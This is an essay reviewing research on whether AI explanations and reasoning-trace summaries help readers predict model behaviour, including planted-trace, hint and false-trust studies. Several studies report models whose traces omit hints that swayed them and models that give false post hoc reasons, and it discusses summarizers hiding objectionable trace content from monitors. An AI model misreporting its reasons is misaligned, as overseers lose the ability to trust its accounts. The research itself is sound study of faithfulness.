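In a deliberately silly example from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a language model's explanation of its behaviour is that it refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, anyone can use it to predict which requests the model will refuse, including harmless ones.

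Predicting the model's output is different from finding the correct answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a user study of bird image classifiers in which a response succeeded only if it matched the classifier's choice. A participant who named the right bird therefore failed if the classifier had misidentified it. By contrast, the annotators who guessed PolitiFact's verdicts from explanations were looking for the correct answer.

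Language models are inexpensive to use as predictors, but they tend to solve the task themselves instead of predicting the target model's answer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) chose test inputs so that the target model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score only 50%. On IMDB film reviews, the predictors gave the correct label nearly every time, whatever explanations they had read. Telling them explicitly to imitate the target model generally made their predictions worse. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of explanations.

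### Explanations that give away the label

A predictor can also succeed because of *label leakage*, which occurs when the explanation contains the answer. For example, "Negative, because the film is bad" gives the label but no information about how the classifier reached it.

Explanations very commonly leak the label, meaning that it can be predicted from the explanation alone. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a T5 model as the predictor. Given only the explanation, it correctly predicted the label for about 85% of human explanations in a set of common-sense questions and 97% in e-SNLI. The researchers don't consider leakage a fault in itself, but they wanted to know what else the explanations conveyed.

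They therefore sorted explanations into those that leak and those that don't. For each example, the gain is 1 if the predictor is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is:

LAS = ½ × (average gain in the leaking group + average gain in the non-leaking group)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 100%. The other ten lower its accuracy from 70% to 60%. The average gain over all 100 explanations is 17 percentage points, but LAS is ½ × (20 − 10) = 5 points.

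The adjustment makes a large difference for joint models. With explanations from a model much like WT5, the predictor correctly guessed 99.97% of the labels on e-SNLI, but LAS was only 4.3 points, about the same as for human explanations. Another joint model, which wrote its explanations without taking its own label into account, had an LAS of −15.8. The two models' explanations were equally close to the human ones by a word-overlap score similar to ROUGE. Leakage predicted crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality better than anything else the researchers measured.

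LAS limits how much leakage can raise the score but doesn't remove the effect. In the leaking group, the predictor will nearly always be right after reading the explanation, so the gain is roughly the share of cases it would have got wrong without the explanation. A text consisting only of "the label is negative" would produce the same gain.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps readers predict its answer to a different input. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one such test, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, is hard to get in Casablanca because people in a mostly Muslim country don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible, and it led readers to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was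 hard to find there too. When the researchers asked, it answered that it was not.

Chen and colleagues score explanations on two properties. *Precision* is the share of altered questions, among those the explanation bears on, where the reader's expectation matches the model's answer. *Generality* is how varied those questions are. On yes/no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, so plausibility ratings wouldn't identify the explanations that help people predict the model's answers.

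An explanation can give away the model's answer even when the test uses an altered input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage. In one example, the model states in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question asks when that office was founded.

### Measuring the gain from an explanation

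Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader who hasn't seen any explanation may still expect GPT-4 to know that penguins can't fly.

The researchers behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore had each predictor guess twice. Both times, it saw the original input, the target model's answer and an altered input, but it saw the explanation only once. Since the predictor already had the answer, an explanation that merely repeated the label told it nothing new. They calculated the *normalized simulatability gain* as:

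normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, the gain is 0.04. Without them, the predictor was wrong in 0.20 of cases, so the normalized gain is 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.20, a net reduction of one fifth in its errors. A rise from 0.50 to 0.54 would give a normalized gain of only 0.08. The maximum is 1, and a negative value means that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

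The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which their makers have since replaced with newer ones. The questions came from seven tabular datasets, where each row lists the features of one case. The researchers turned the rows into short profiles and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to resign. For six datasets, the altered input was another real profile that differed in at most two features. The seventh contained computer-generated dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as predictors.

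Explanations made predictions of the model's behaviour more accurate overall for all 18 models. Accuracy was 64% to 75% without explanations and 70% to 82% with them, and the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain averaged 42.8% on the diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where explanations from the Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

Random variation in the target models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. For the largest Gemma model, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have given a normalized gain of 91%, compared with 35% using the explanations.

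Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was for the car to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve. "Highly misleading" may be too harsh for some of these explanations, because the count includes cases that all five predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

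For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers compared the explanations written for users with the reasoning traces. The explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722, yet the explanations gave the higher normalized gain. The researchers suggest this is because the important factors are harder to find in a long trace, and because only the explanation had to name them. The explanations weren't summaries of the traces, so the result doesn't show that shortening a trace would help.

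### Using another model's explanation

Explanations could improve predictions even if they contain nothing specific to the target model. For example, a competent discussion of a patient's risk factors might help the predictor no matter who wrote it.

To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models of each family and left out predictors related to the models involved. The table gives the normalized gains, with the differences calculated before rounding.

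| Target models | Own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 (2.1–3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 (0.9–2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 (3.5–5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 (1.6–2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 (1.8–3.6) |

The models' own explanations improved predictions more than the substitutes did in every family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. But the substitutes still achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. The difference is smaller in terms of accuracy. In the main experiment, predictors without explanations were wrong about 28% of the time, so three points of normalized gain correspond to less than one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

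In individual cases, whether a predictor is right can depend on which model's explanation it has. One profile described a woman who had a degree, worked in a low-paid, entry-level sales job and had been with the company for less than three years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave. GPT-5.2 cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet cited the low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. The altered profile gave her a postgraduate education and three to five years at the company, and GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's. The two models are real counterparts of classifiers A and B, which gave the boat review the same label for different reasons.

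The researchers take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Access to their own reasoning traces may explain part of the advantage, but Gemma 3 models don't produce such traces and still had a small one. The advantage could also have more ordinary causes. A model that gives a lot of weight to salary when it judges employees will probably do the same when it writes about them, without examining its own computation. The researchers also randomised whether the answer or the explanation came first, and an explanation written first could have influenced the answer.

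### What the swap implies for a separate summarizer

A summarizer that receives only a text and a label is in much the same position as the substitute model. Its summaries may often help readers predict the classifier, because competent models tend to rely on the same sensible features. So a high normalized gain means little unless testers compare it, as in an insertion test, with the result for a summarizer that had no access to the classifier.

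The experiment probably makes separate summarizers look better than they are. Each substitute explanation came from a model that had chosen the same answer as the model being explained, and the researchers excluded cases where no model from another family had done so. When a classifier makes an unusual mistake, a separate summarizer has to explain a label it wouldn't have chosen, and the reasons it gives are less likely to match the classifier's.

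It is also unclear whether the result would hold for documents. Each profile in the six real datasets had only 8 to 13 features, so any explainer could discuss most of them. A document has thousands of words, and few outside summarizers would think to mention a cue such as a boat. The advantage of a model's own summary could be much larger for documents, if the model can report such cues at all.

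Hong and Roth's experiment with Wikipedia passages is somewhat closer to this situation. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer a second question about a passage, with or without an explanation of their first answer. Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much, when it was predicting the other two models' answers.

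Quoting the sentence that most influenced the answer raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points, while having a language model rewrite the selected evidence as a fluent sentence raised them by only about 2 points. This favours extractive summaries, at least for questions whose answers are phrases copied from a short passage.

### When prediction and mechanism come apart

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses the normalized gain to measure faithfulness, which assumes that an accurate account of a model's reasoning will help people predict its answers. But an accurate account can fail to help them, and they can also be helped by an inaccurate one.

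An explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour even if it names a feature that is only correlated with the real cause. Suppose a model uses whether a patient has gone through menopause to predict whether her breast cancer will return, but the explanation cites her age. Age and menopausal status usually change together in real profiles, so the explanation will often lead to the right prediction of the model's output. Drawing altered inputs from real data keeps them realistic, but it also preserves these correlations. A tester could tell the two features apart by comparing the model's outputs for women of the same age who have and haven't gone through menopause.

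Explanations may also help by making the original answer seem more settled. When the target model's answer stayed the same across a pair, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Any text that argues firmly for the original answer might produce part of this improvement, which could be one reason other models' explanations worked so well.

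Conversely, a true explanation can be too complex to use. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly faithfully, but no person could predict anything from them. A less extreme case is a classifier that combines forty weak cues, each of which matters only when certain others are present. An accurate list of these rules might not help a reader predict the label, while a rough summary such as "mostly the tone of the last paragraph" could.

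The gain also depends on who makes the predictions. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to yes/no questions. The average improvement was about 31 points for a weaker language model but 15 for a stronger one, which was already more accurate without explanations. A small gain can therefore mean that the explanation was poor, that the predictor couldn't use it, or that the predictor already had the information in it.

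### An experiment for summaries of long documents

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to longer inputs and free-text answers. GPT-4 Turbo summarized news articles and explained in general terms what it included, such as the key event. The researchers split each explanation into separate points and checked whether the model followed them when summarizing a new article. It followed 81% to 89% of the points for news, but only 51% to 59% when the task was to give medical advice. The news summaries were the output to be predicted, not the explanations, and the researchers did not compare predictions made with and without an explanation.

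A test of summaries as explanations could combine that work with the design of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Suppose a model sorts long letters of complaint into urgent and not urgent:

1. For each letter, the researchers prepare several altered versions by replacing one or two passages with passages from similar letters. They do this before anyone writes a summary, so that the changes don't favour a particular method.
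2. They run the target model several times on every version and record how often it gives each label.
3. They collect summaries of equal length from three sources: the target model itself, a system that builds the summary from the target model's sentence scores, and a separate summarizer that receives only the letter and the label. Randomly chosen sentences serve as a further control.
4. The predictor sees the original letter, its label and an altered version, and guesses the new label, first without a summary and then with one.

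The main result would be the difference between the two summaries. Suppose accuracy is 0.70 without a summary, 0.76 with the separate summarizer's summary and 0.79 with the target model's own. The normalized gains are then 0.20 and 0.30. The gain of 0.20 measures how much a good summary of the letter helps, and the extra 0.10 might reflect knowledge of the target model.

The researchers need to select the letters carefully, because a predictor that can judge urgency itself will hardly need a summary. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the target model is wrong. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, kept only altered questions on which the predictor and the target model disagreed about the correct answer. Selecting cases this way makes the test more sensitive but lowers the predictor's accuracy without a summary,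 so the researchers should also report results for an ordinary sample of letters.

It would take thousands of altered letters to detect a difference as small as the one between the models' own explanations and the substitutes. An easier check would be to train two classifiers that give most letters the same label for different reasons, one relying on threats of legal action and the other on the length of the delay. If swapping their summaries makes no difference to predictions of their behaviour, the summaries carry no usable information about which classifier produced the label.

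## Summaries of a model's own reasoning

According to OpenAI, a model's reasoning trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Most users of commercial models never see the trace, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer a summary of it. This summary condenses text that the target model wrote before answering, rather than text that someone else wrote, such as a film review. That makes it a better candidate for explaining the answer, provided that the trace influenced the answer and the summary reports the trace accurately.

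### What users see in place of the trace

OpenAI introduced the practice with its o1 models and explained why in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company hoped to monitor raw traces, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user. It argued that this would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with its policies. It also didn't want to show users a trace that hadn't been trained this way. OpenAI cited user experience and competitive advantage as well, and conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

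A separate model wrote the summaries for these early products. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 shared a summarizer, which OpenAI had trained to avoid disallowed content. ChatGPT's research tool used the model o3-mini, with special instructions, as its summarizer, according to OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the summarizer scores 0.95 for output that doesn't violate company policy, but a summary could meet that standard and still misreport the trace.

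OpenAI still keeps the raw reasoning hidden. Developers using its models have to request a summary, and the current guide doesn't name the summarizer. The guide's sample summary comes from a model asked for the capital of France. It describes the answer as a well-known fact, then discusses adding "just a hint of that charm" about the city's history and art. The model's answer is "The capital of France is Paris," so most of the summary describes a plan that had no visible effect on the answer.

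Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current documentation for its Claude models, gives the most explicit account. Any reasoning text that developers see is a summary written by a different model from the one they are using. Anthropic says it does this to prevent misuse while keeping the benefits of thinking, and that the summaries preserve the key ideas. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no summary unless the developer requests one. The thinking model never receives the summary, so the summary cannot have influenced the answer and is a post hoc explanation, even if the reasoning trace is not.

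Google's guide to its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models also describes summaries as optional. It doesn't name the summarizer or give a reason for withholding the raw thoughts. It recommends that developers study the summaries when an answer is unexpected, to see how the model "broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion". That advice is good only if the summary accurately describes that process.

### An argument with two premises

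Someone who treats a reasoning summary as an explanation is relying on an argument like this:

1. The trace reflects what led the model to its answer.
2. The summary keeps what matters in the trace.
3. The summary therefore shows what led the model to its answer.

Either premise can be false while the other is true. The trace may omit a cause, which a summarizer working from the trace can't restore, or the summarizer may drop a cause that the trace includes. Users of a closed model can't check either premise directly because they can't read the trace. OpenAI had doubts about the first premise, warning in the o1 card that traces "may not be fully legible and faithful in the future or even now".

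Here is an invented trace from a model that has to label the boat review:

1. Probably negative, since films about boats usually get bad reviews.
2. Let me count sentences. Two are praise and three are complaints.
3. I can't tell whether the one about the daughter is praise, so counting won't settle it.
4. The reviewer was bored for most of the film. That fits.
5. The label is negative.

A good summary would be: "The model guessed 'negative' because the film was about a boat. It started counting positive and negative sentences, abandoned the count, and then found that the reviewer's boredom matched its guess."

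A misleading summary would be "The model compared the praise with the complaints, noted that the reviewer was bored for most of the film, and labelled the review negative."

Everything in the misleading summary has a basis in the trace, so it would probably pass a check for factual consistency. But it leaves out the guess in line 1, so the boredom looks like the reason for the label. It also doesn't mention that the count was inconclusive, a fact that might have prompted a careful reader to look at the review again.

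The good summary could still be wrong about the model. Suppose the label stays negative when "boat" is changed to "car", but changes to positive when the last sentence of the review is deleted. Then the boredom affected the label and the model's remark about boats did not. The good summary would describe the trace accurately but misdescribe how the model chose the label, and the misleading summary would happen to be closer to what the model did.

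### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can test the first premise with a version of the insertion test. They add a hint to a question, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B", and check whether a model that switches to B mentions the hint in its trace. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) report in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the 2025 paper, like earlier work, found that models frequently base their answers on hints that their traces don't mention.

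A user would want to know if a hint changed the model's answer, but if the reasoning trace doesn't mention the hint, even an accurate summary of the trace would omit it.

### Text planted in the trace

A trace might also have no effect on the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting sentences into the traces of three open models. They used 50 requests for lists, each with one item that the model almost always included, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

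The planted sentences told the model to leave the item out. The reason given was hatred of humans in the "extreme" version and something milder in the "plausible" version, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model then continued the trace as if it had written the sentences itself. Hao and colleagues collected 100 answers per model for each request and condition, 45,000 in all. Afterwards, they asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item and counted how many answers gave the planted reason.

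| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the item, unaltered trace (%) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Lists with the item, extreme reason planted (%) | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lists with the item, plausible reason planted (%) | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Answers that admit the extreme reason (%) | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Answers that admit the plausible reason (%) | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |

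The text of a trace can change a model's answer. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the planted sentences were blunt instructions and few natural steps are so direct. It also doesn't rule out causes of the answer that don't appear in the trace.

The models' later answers mostly did not explain what had happened. When asked about Einstein, for example, they said they had wanted a diversity of fields, among other reasons. The true rates of admission may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because Hao and colleagues report one follow-up question for each of the 30,000 altered traces. That total would include cases where the list still contained the item, so the model had no omission to explain.

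These results favour summarising a model's reasoning over asking the model for an explanation afterwards. The trace contained the planted reason, so an accurate summary would have revealed it even when the model's later explanation didn't.

### Measuring which steps change the answer

Du and colleagues measured the effect of each step without planting anything. They cut a trace off after a step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations reached the original answer. They then compared this share with the share before the step:

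advantage of a step = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before the step)

Suppose the model that labelled the boat review reaches "negative" in 60% of continuations that start before its remark about boats and in 95% of those that start after it. The remark then has an advantage of 0.35. If the line about boredom then raises the share from 95% to 96%, its advantage is only 0.01.

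Two steps from a real trace on a geometry problem show how hard it is to guess these values. One step mentioned a possible error in the problem setup and a plan to check again, but it changed nothing. A later step mentioned that the error might be in the coordinates of a particular point. This raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to about 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign.

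Steps like the second are rare. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident that it had shifted the probability by more than 0.1. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote solutions to maths problems in dozens of steps or more with its thinking mode off, and about 2% of those steps were consequential. The share was even lower with thinking mode on.

They also repeated the hint test with this measure. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, now in thinking mode, 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the answer the cue suggested in 37% of cases without the cue and in 95% with it. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. When the question included the cue, the reasoning usually had little effect on the answer, even if it mentioned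 the cue.

The measure can't show whether the model already has the answer at the start, because every continuation in Du and colleagues' experiment included further reasoning. With thinking on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's traces had a better than even chance of reaching the correct answer from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with thinking off. Du and colleagues conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But a high value at the start means only that the model will probably reach the correct answer, and it may still need to write out the steps to do so. To find out whether it already has the answer, one would have to stop it early and make it answer at once.

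### Tasks that a model can't do without the trace

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect traces to matter more on hard tasks. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations one after another each time it computes a token. A search may need any number of steps, and each step may depend on what the last one found. The model can get around the limit by writing intermediate results and reading them when it computes later tokens. If a task needs more steps than the layers can provide, part of the computation has to pass through the text.

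The argument concerns tasks that need more steps as the input grows, so a large enough network may still solve a particular small problem internally. The argument also doesn't show that the written steps mean what a reader takes them to mean. Du and colleagues cite the view that a trace is better understood as stored computational state than as a message.

Their own results fit the idea that difficulty matters. On AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, nearly every response they sampled with thinking mode off contained at least one consequential step. The proportion was lower on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They also cite research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

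In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) looked for the same difference inside a small model, Qwen 3-4B, as it handled requests for music playlists, some of them hateful or harmful. They inserted flawed reasoning halfway through the model's traces and tracked a pattern in its internal state that distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. In cases they called hard, the insertion changed this pattern for many steps. In easy cases, the effect was small and soon faded, as if the model were not using the inserted text.

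In that study, Li and colleagues classed a case as "hard" if the flawed reasoning damaged the model's final decisions, so they had already established that the trace affected the outcome in those cases. The internal measurements also show that the effect persisted through later steps and didn't appear only at the end.

Classifying a short text is usually at the easy end of this range. Google lists classification among the tasks that don't require thinking, and gives the example of deciding whether an email asks for a meeting. A model can probably label a film review without a reasoning trace, so this argument supports a summary of its reasoning on that task less than a summary of its reasoning on a competition problem.

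### What a summarizer has to keep

Even a faithful trace is a poor basis for an explanation if the summarizer can't identify which steps mattered. Du and colleagues tested whether language models can do this from the text of a trace. Without special training, the best of four models scored about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed on one set of problems, and about a sixth on another.

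Training on measured values helped mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues had the trained models rank all the steps and examined the top 0.5%. Of these steps, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, compared with only 8% to 16% when it was right. A perfect ranking could have reached about 72% for right answers. Wrong answers may be easier because the model often commits to them in the step that states the answer, which is simple to spot.

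A commercial summarizer may well be more capable than these models, none of which had more than 32 billion parameters, but it faces the same difficulty if it has only the text to work from. It may have only part of that text if it runs while the model is still reasoning. Anthropic and Google both let developers receive summaries in instalments as the reasoning proceeds, and a summarizer that describes the first few steps immediately has to do so before it is clear which of them will matter.

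The second premise is also ambiguous about what "matters" means. In the experiment with personal conflicts, a sentence in the trace that acknowledges the cue may have an advantage of zero, because the cue in the question has already fixed the answer. A summarizer that kept only consequential steps would then drop this sentence, even though it would be the most useful one in the trace for someone who wants to know why the model gave that answer.

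An argument can also need steps that don't affect the model's answer. Du and colleagues describe a model working out a logical expression piece by piece. If the model would reach the right result from any point, no single step changes the probability of that result, yet a reader can't follow the proof without the steps. A summary that keeps them justifies the answer well, but one meant to explain the model's choice may have to keep different steps.

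A summarizer trained to avoid certain content can leave out the cause of a prediction. OpenAI did not apply policy training to the trace but trained its early summarizer to avoid disallowed content, so the summary was most likely to differ from the trace where the trace contained something objectionable. If hatred of humans appeared in the trace as the reason for omitting Einstein, a summarizer with such training might tone that down or leave it out, and the summary would look harmless.

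#### A real trace and its summary

Open models let readers compare a reasoning trace with its summary. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace from DeepSeek-R1 alongside summaries that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each phase. In the problem, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet. Her parents give her $15, her grandparents give her twice as much, and the question is how much more she needs.

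DeepSeek-R1 adds $50, $15 and $30 to get $95, then arrives at the correct answer, $5. It spends much of the remaining trace checking this answer. According to Gemini's summary, the model "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". The methods in the trace are repeating the sums, rereading the question, and writing an equation that adds the same three amounts. If the model had misread the problem, the sums and the equation would both have repeated the mistake.

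DeepSeek-R1's trace also includes a doubt about whether Betty has the money from her relatives yet, but the model counts it because they have promised it. None of the phase summaries mentions this assumption, although it is the only point in the problem where a reader might reasonably disagree. The summary's wording makes the checking look more independent, and the answer more certain, than the trace does.

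Omissions do harm when they change what a reader would conclude, but other omissions can make a text clearer or more useful. The geometry trace would be easier to understand without the check that changed nothing, and the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped predictors more than the models' long traces did.

Researchers could measure this on open models by combining a summarizer with Du's method. They would first find the consequential steps in a set of traces by resampling, and mark every doubt, abandoned attempt and mention of a hint. After the summarizer condensed the traces, they would count how many of the marked passages remained. They could compare these counts with those for summaries of the same length built from randomly chosen steps. They could also check whether readers of the summary can tell when a trace states the answer before deriving it.

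### ReTrace: labelling the trace instead of replacing it

Felder and colleagues' system, ReTrace, first shows users a one-sentence summary of each phase of a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning trace, and lets them click through to the original wording. To identify the phases, it splits the trace into numbered steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro groups consecutive steps into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and settling on a final answer. Each phase has smaller parts with labels such as "Try Alternative" and "Abandonment".

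The system has two displays. One fills the screen with a block for each phase. The other is a timeline where a phase's length depends on its number of steps, so a user can quickly see whether the model found an answer early and spent most of the trace checking it. Both show information that a short paragraph usually omits, such as the order of the steps and abandoned attempts.

In a study of the system, 18 people each examined three traces, one with each of the two displays and one as plain text. The traces came from a reading question, a simple maths problem and a logic puzzle.

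| Median result | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

The large improvement in the second row means little, because both displays showed the share of each phase and participants only had to read it off. The better summaries of the model's strategy are more relevant, although they were scored on a scale with only three levels. Participants weren't significantly faster with ReTrace, but 17 of the 18 preferred one of its displays to the plain text.

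The displays didn't consistently help with the harder task of finding the step where the model became confident of its answer. Thirteen participants found it with the blocks, 11 with plain text and only eight with the timeline. Four people who used the displays chose a much earlier step, in the first-solution phase. One of them said that the model had already solved all three problems by then, and that all the logic was in that phase. They were wrong by the study's marking, but they had noticed that an answer can be in place long before the trace ends, which matters for the first premise.

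Nearly everyone correctly judged whether the model's answer was right (17 of 18 with plain text, 17 of 18 with the blocks and 16 of 18 with the timeline). The problems were easy enough for participants to solve themselves, so we can't tell from this study whether ReTrace helps people catch mistakes.

ReTrace addresses only the second premise. Felder and colleagues don't claim that a trace matches the model's underlying computation, and a hint missing from the trace will be missing from the display too. The labels can also be wrong. In the wallet example, the step where DeepSeek-R1 repeats its sums and gets $5 again has the label "Correction", which the scheme defines as fixing an assumption or a calculation. Nothing needed fixing, and the scheme's label for rechecking without progress is "Re-examine". Someone who saw only the labels would think the model had made a mistake and fixed it, but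 a ReTrace reader can open the original steps with one more click and see that it hadn't.

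## How explanations and summaries affect readers' trust

Participants in the ReTrace study could check the model's answers by solving the problems themselves. An explanation matters more when readers can't do this and must decide whether to believe the model. A convincing text will make them accept more answers, but this helps only if the extra answers are correct. A useful explanation should increase *warranted trust*, which means accepting correct answers, while also leading readers to reject wrong ones.

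Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measure the opposite, which they call *false trust*:

false trust = (wrong answers that readers accept) ÷ (all answers that readers accept)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and half are wrong. Without an explanation, a reader accepts 30 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 27 ÷ 57 = 47%. With an explanation, the reader accepts 37 right answers and 29 wrong ones, so false trust falls to 29 ÷ 66 = 44%, even though the reader accepts two more wrong answers. A reader who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, has a false trust of zero but gains very little from the model. It is therefore safer to count the right and wrong answers that readers accept separately.

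### Reasoning summaries on hard science problems

Palod and colleagues used problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who would recognize the terms but could seldom solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of these texts:

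- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- an argument that the answer was right, written afterwards by another model, DeepSeek-V3
- arguments for and against the answer, also by DeepSeek-V3

Accuracy in the table is the share of judgements that were correct, so guessing would give about 50%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | False trust (%) | Accuracy (%) |
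|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 60.4 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

(The paper's appendix gives an accuracy of 53.1% for the answer alone and 57.5% for the summary, which fit the acceptance rates better.)

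A summary can leave out the steps a reader needs to check an answer. In one sample problem, R1 solves an integral by applying a symmetry rule, checking that the rule is valid, and then working through the integration line by line. The summary gives the rule without the check and replaces the working with "After performing the necessary calculations". R1's answer was right, but if it had made a mistake in the working, a reader could not have found it from the summary.

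### Checking the conclusions against the results

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest when participants saw the answer alone. Yet they conclude that reasoning traces and post hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They concede the discrepancy in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. But they deliberately chose participants who couldn't check the answers, so limited knowledge is a poor reason to discount the comparison.

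The conclusion is slightly better supported if it is about how many wrong answers people accepted. People who read the one-sided argument accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, 3.8 percentage points more than people who saw only the answer. Reading the full trace made no difference, and people who read the summary accepted 3.2 points less than the answer-only group.

The paper also states that only the arguments for and against led people to both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summary did both too, by smaller margins.

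These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 3.2 points is about three answers. The significance tests only compare each group with the one that saw arguments for and against, so none of them compares the summary or the trace with the answer alone.

Two of the tests on accuracy and acceptance had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Compared with people who saw both sides, those who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging correctly (p = 0.032), and those who saw the one-sided argument had 73% higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). Neither result would be significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons per outcome, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. People who saw summaries and those who saw two-sided arguments did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how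 many wrong answers they accepted. Seeing both sides also didn't significantly reduce the acceptance of wrong answers compared with seeing only the answer (p = 0.156).

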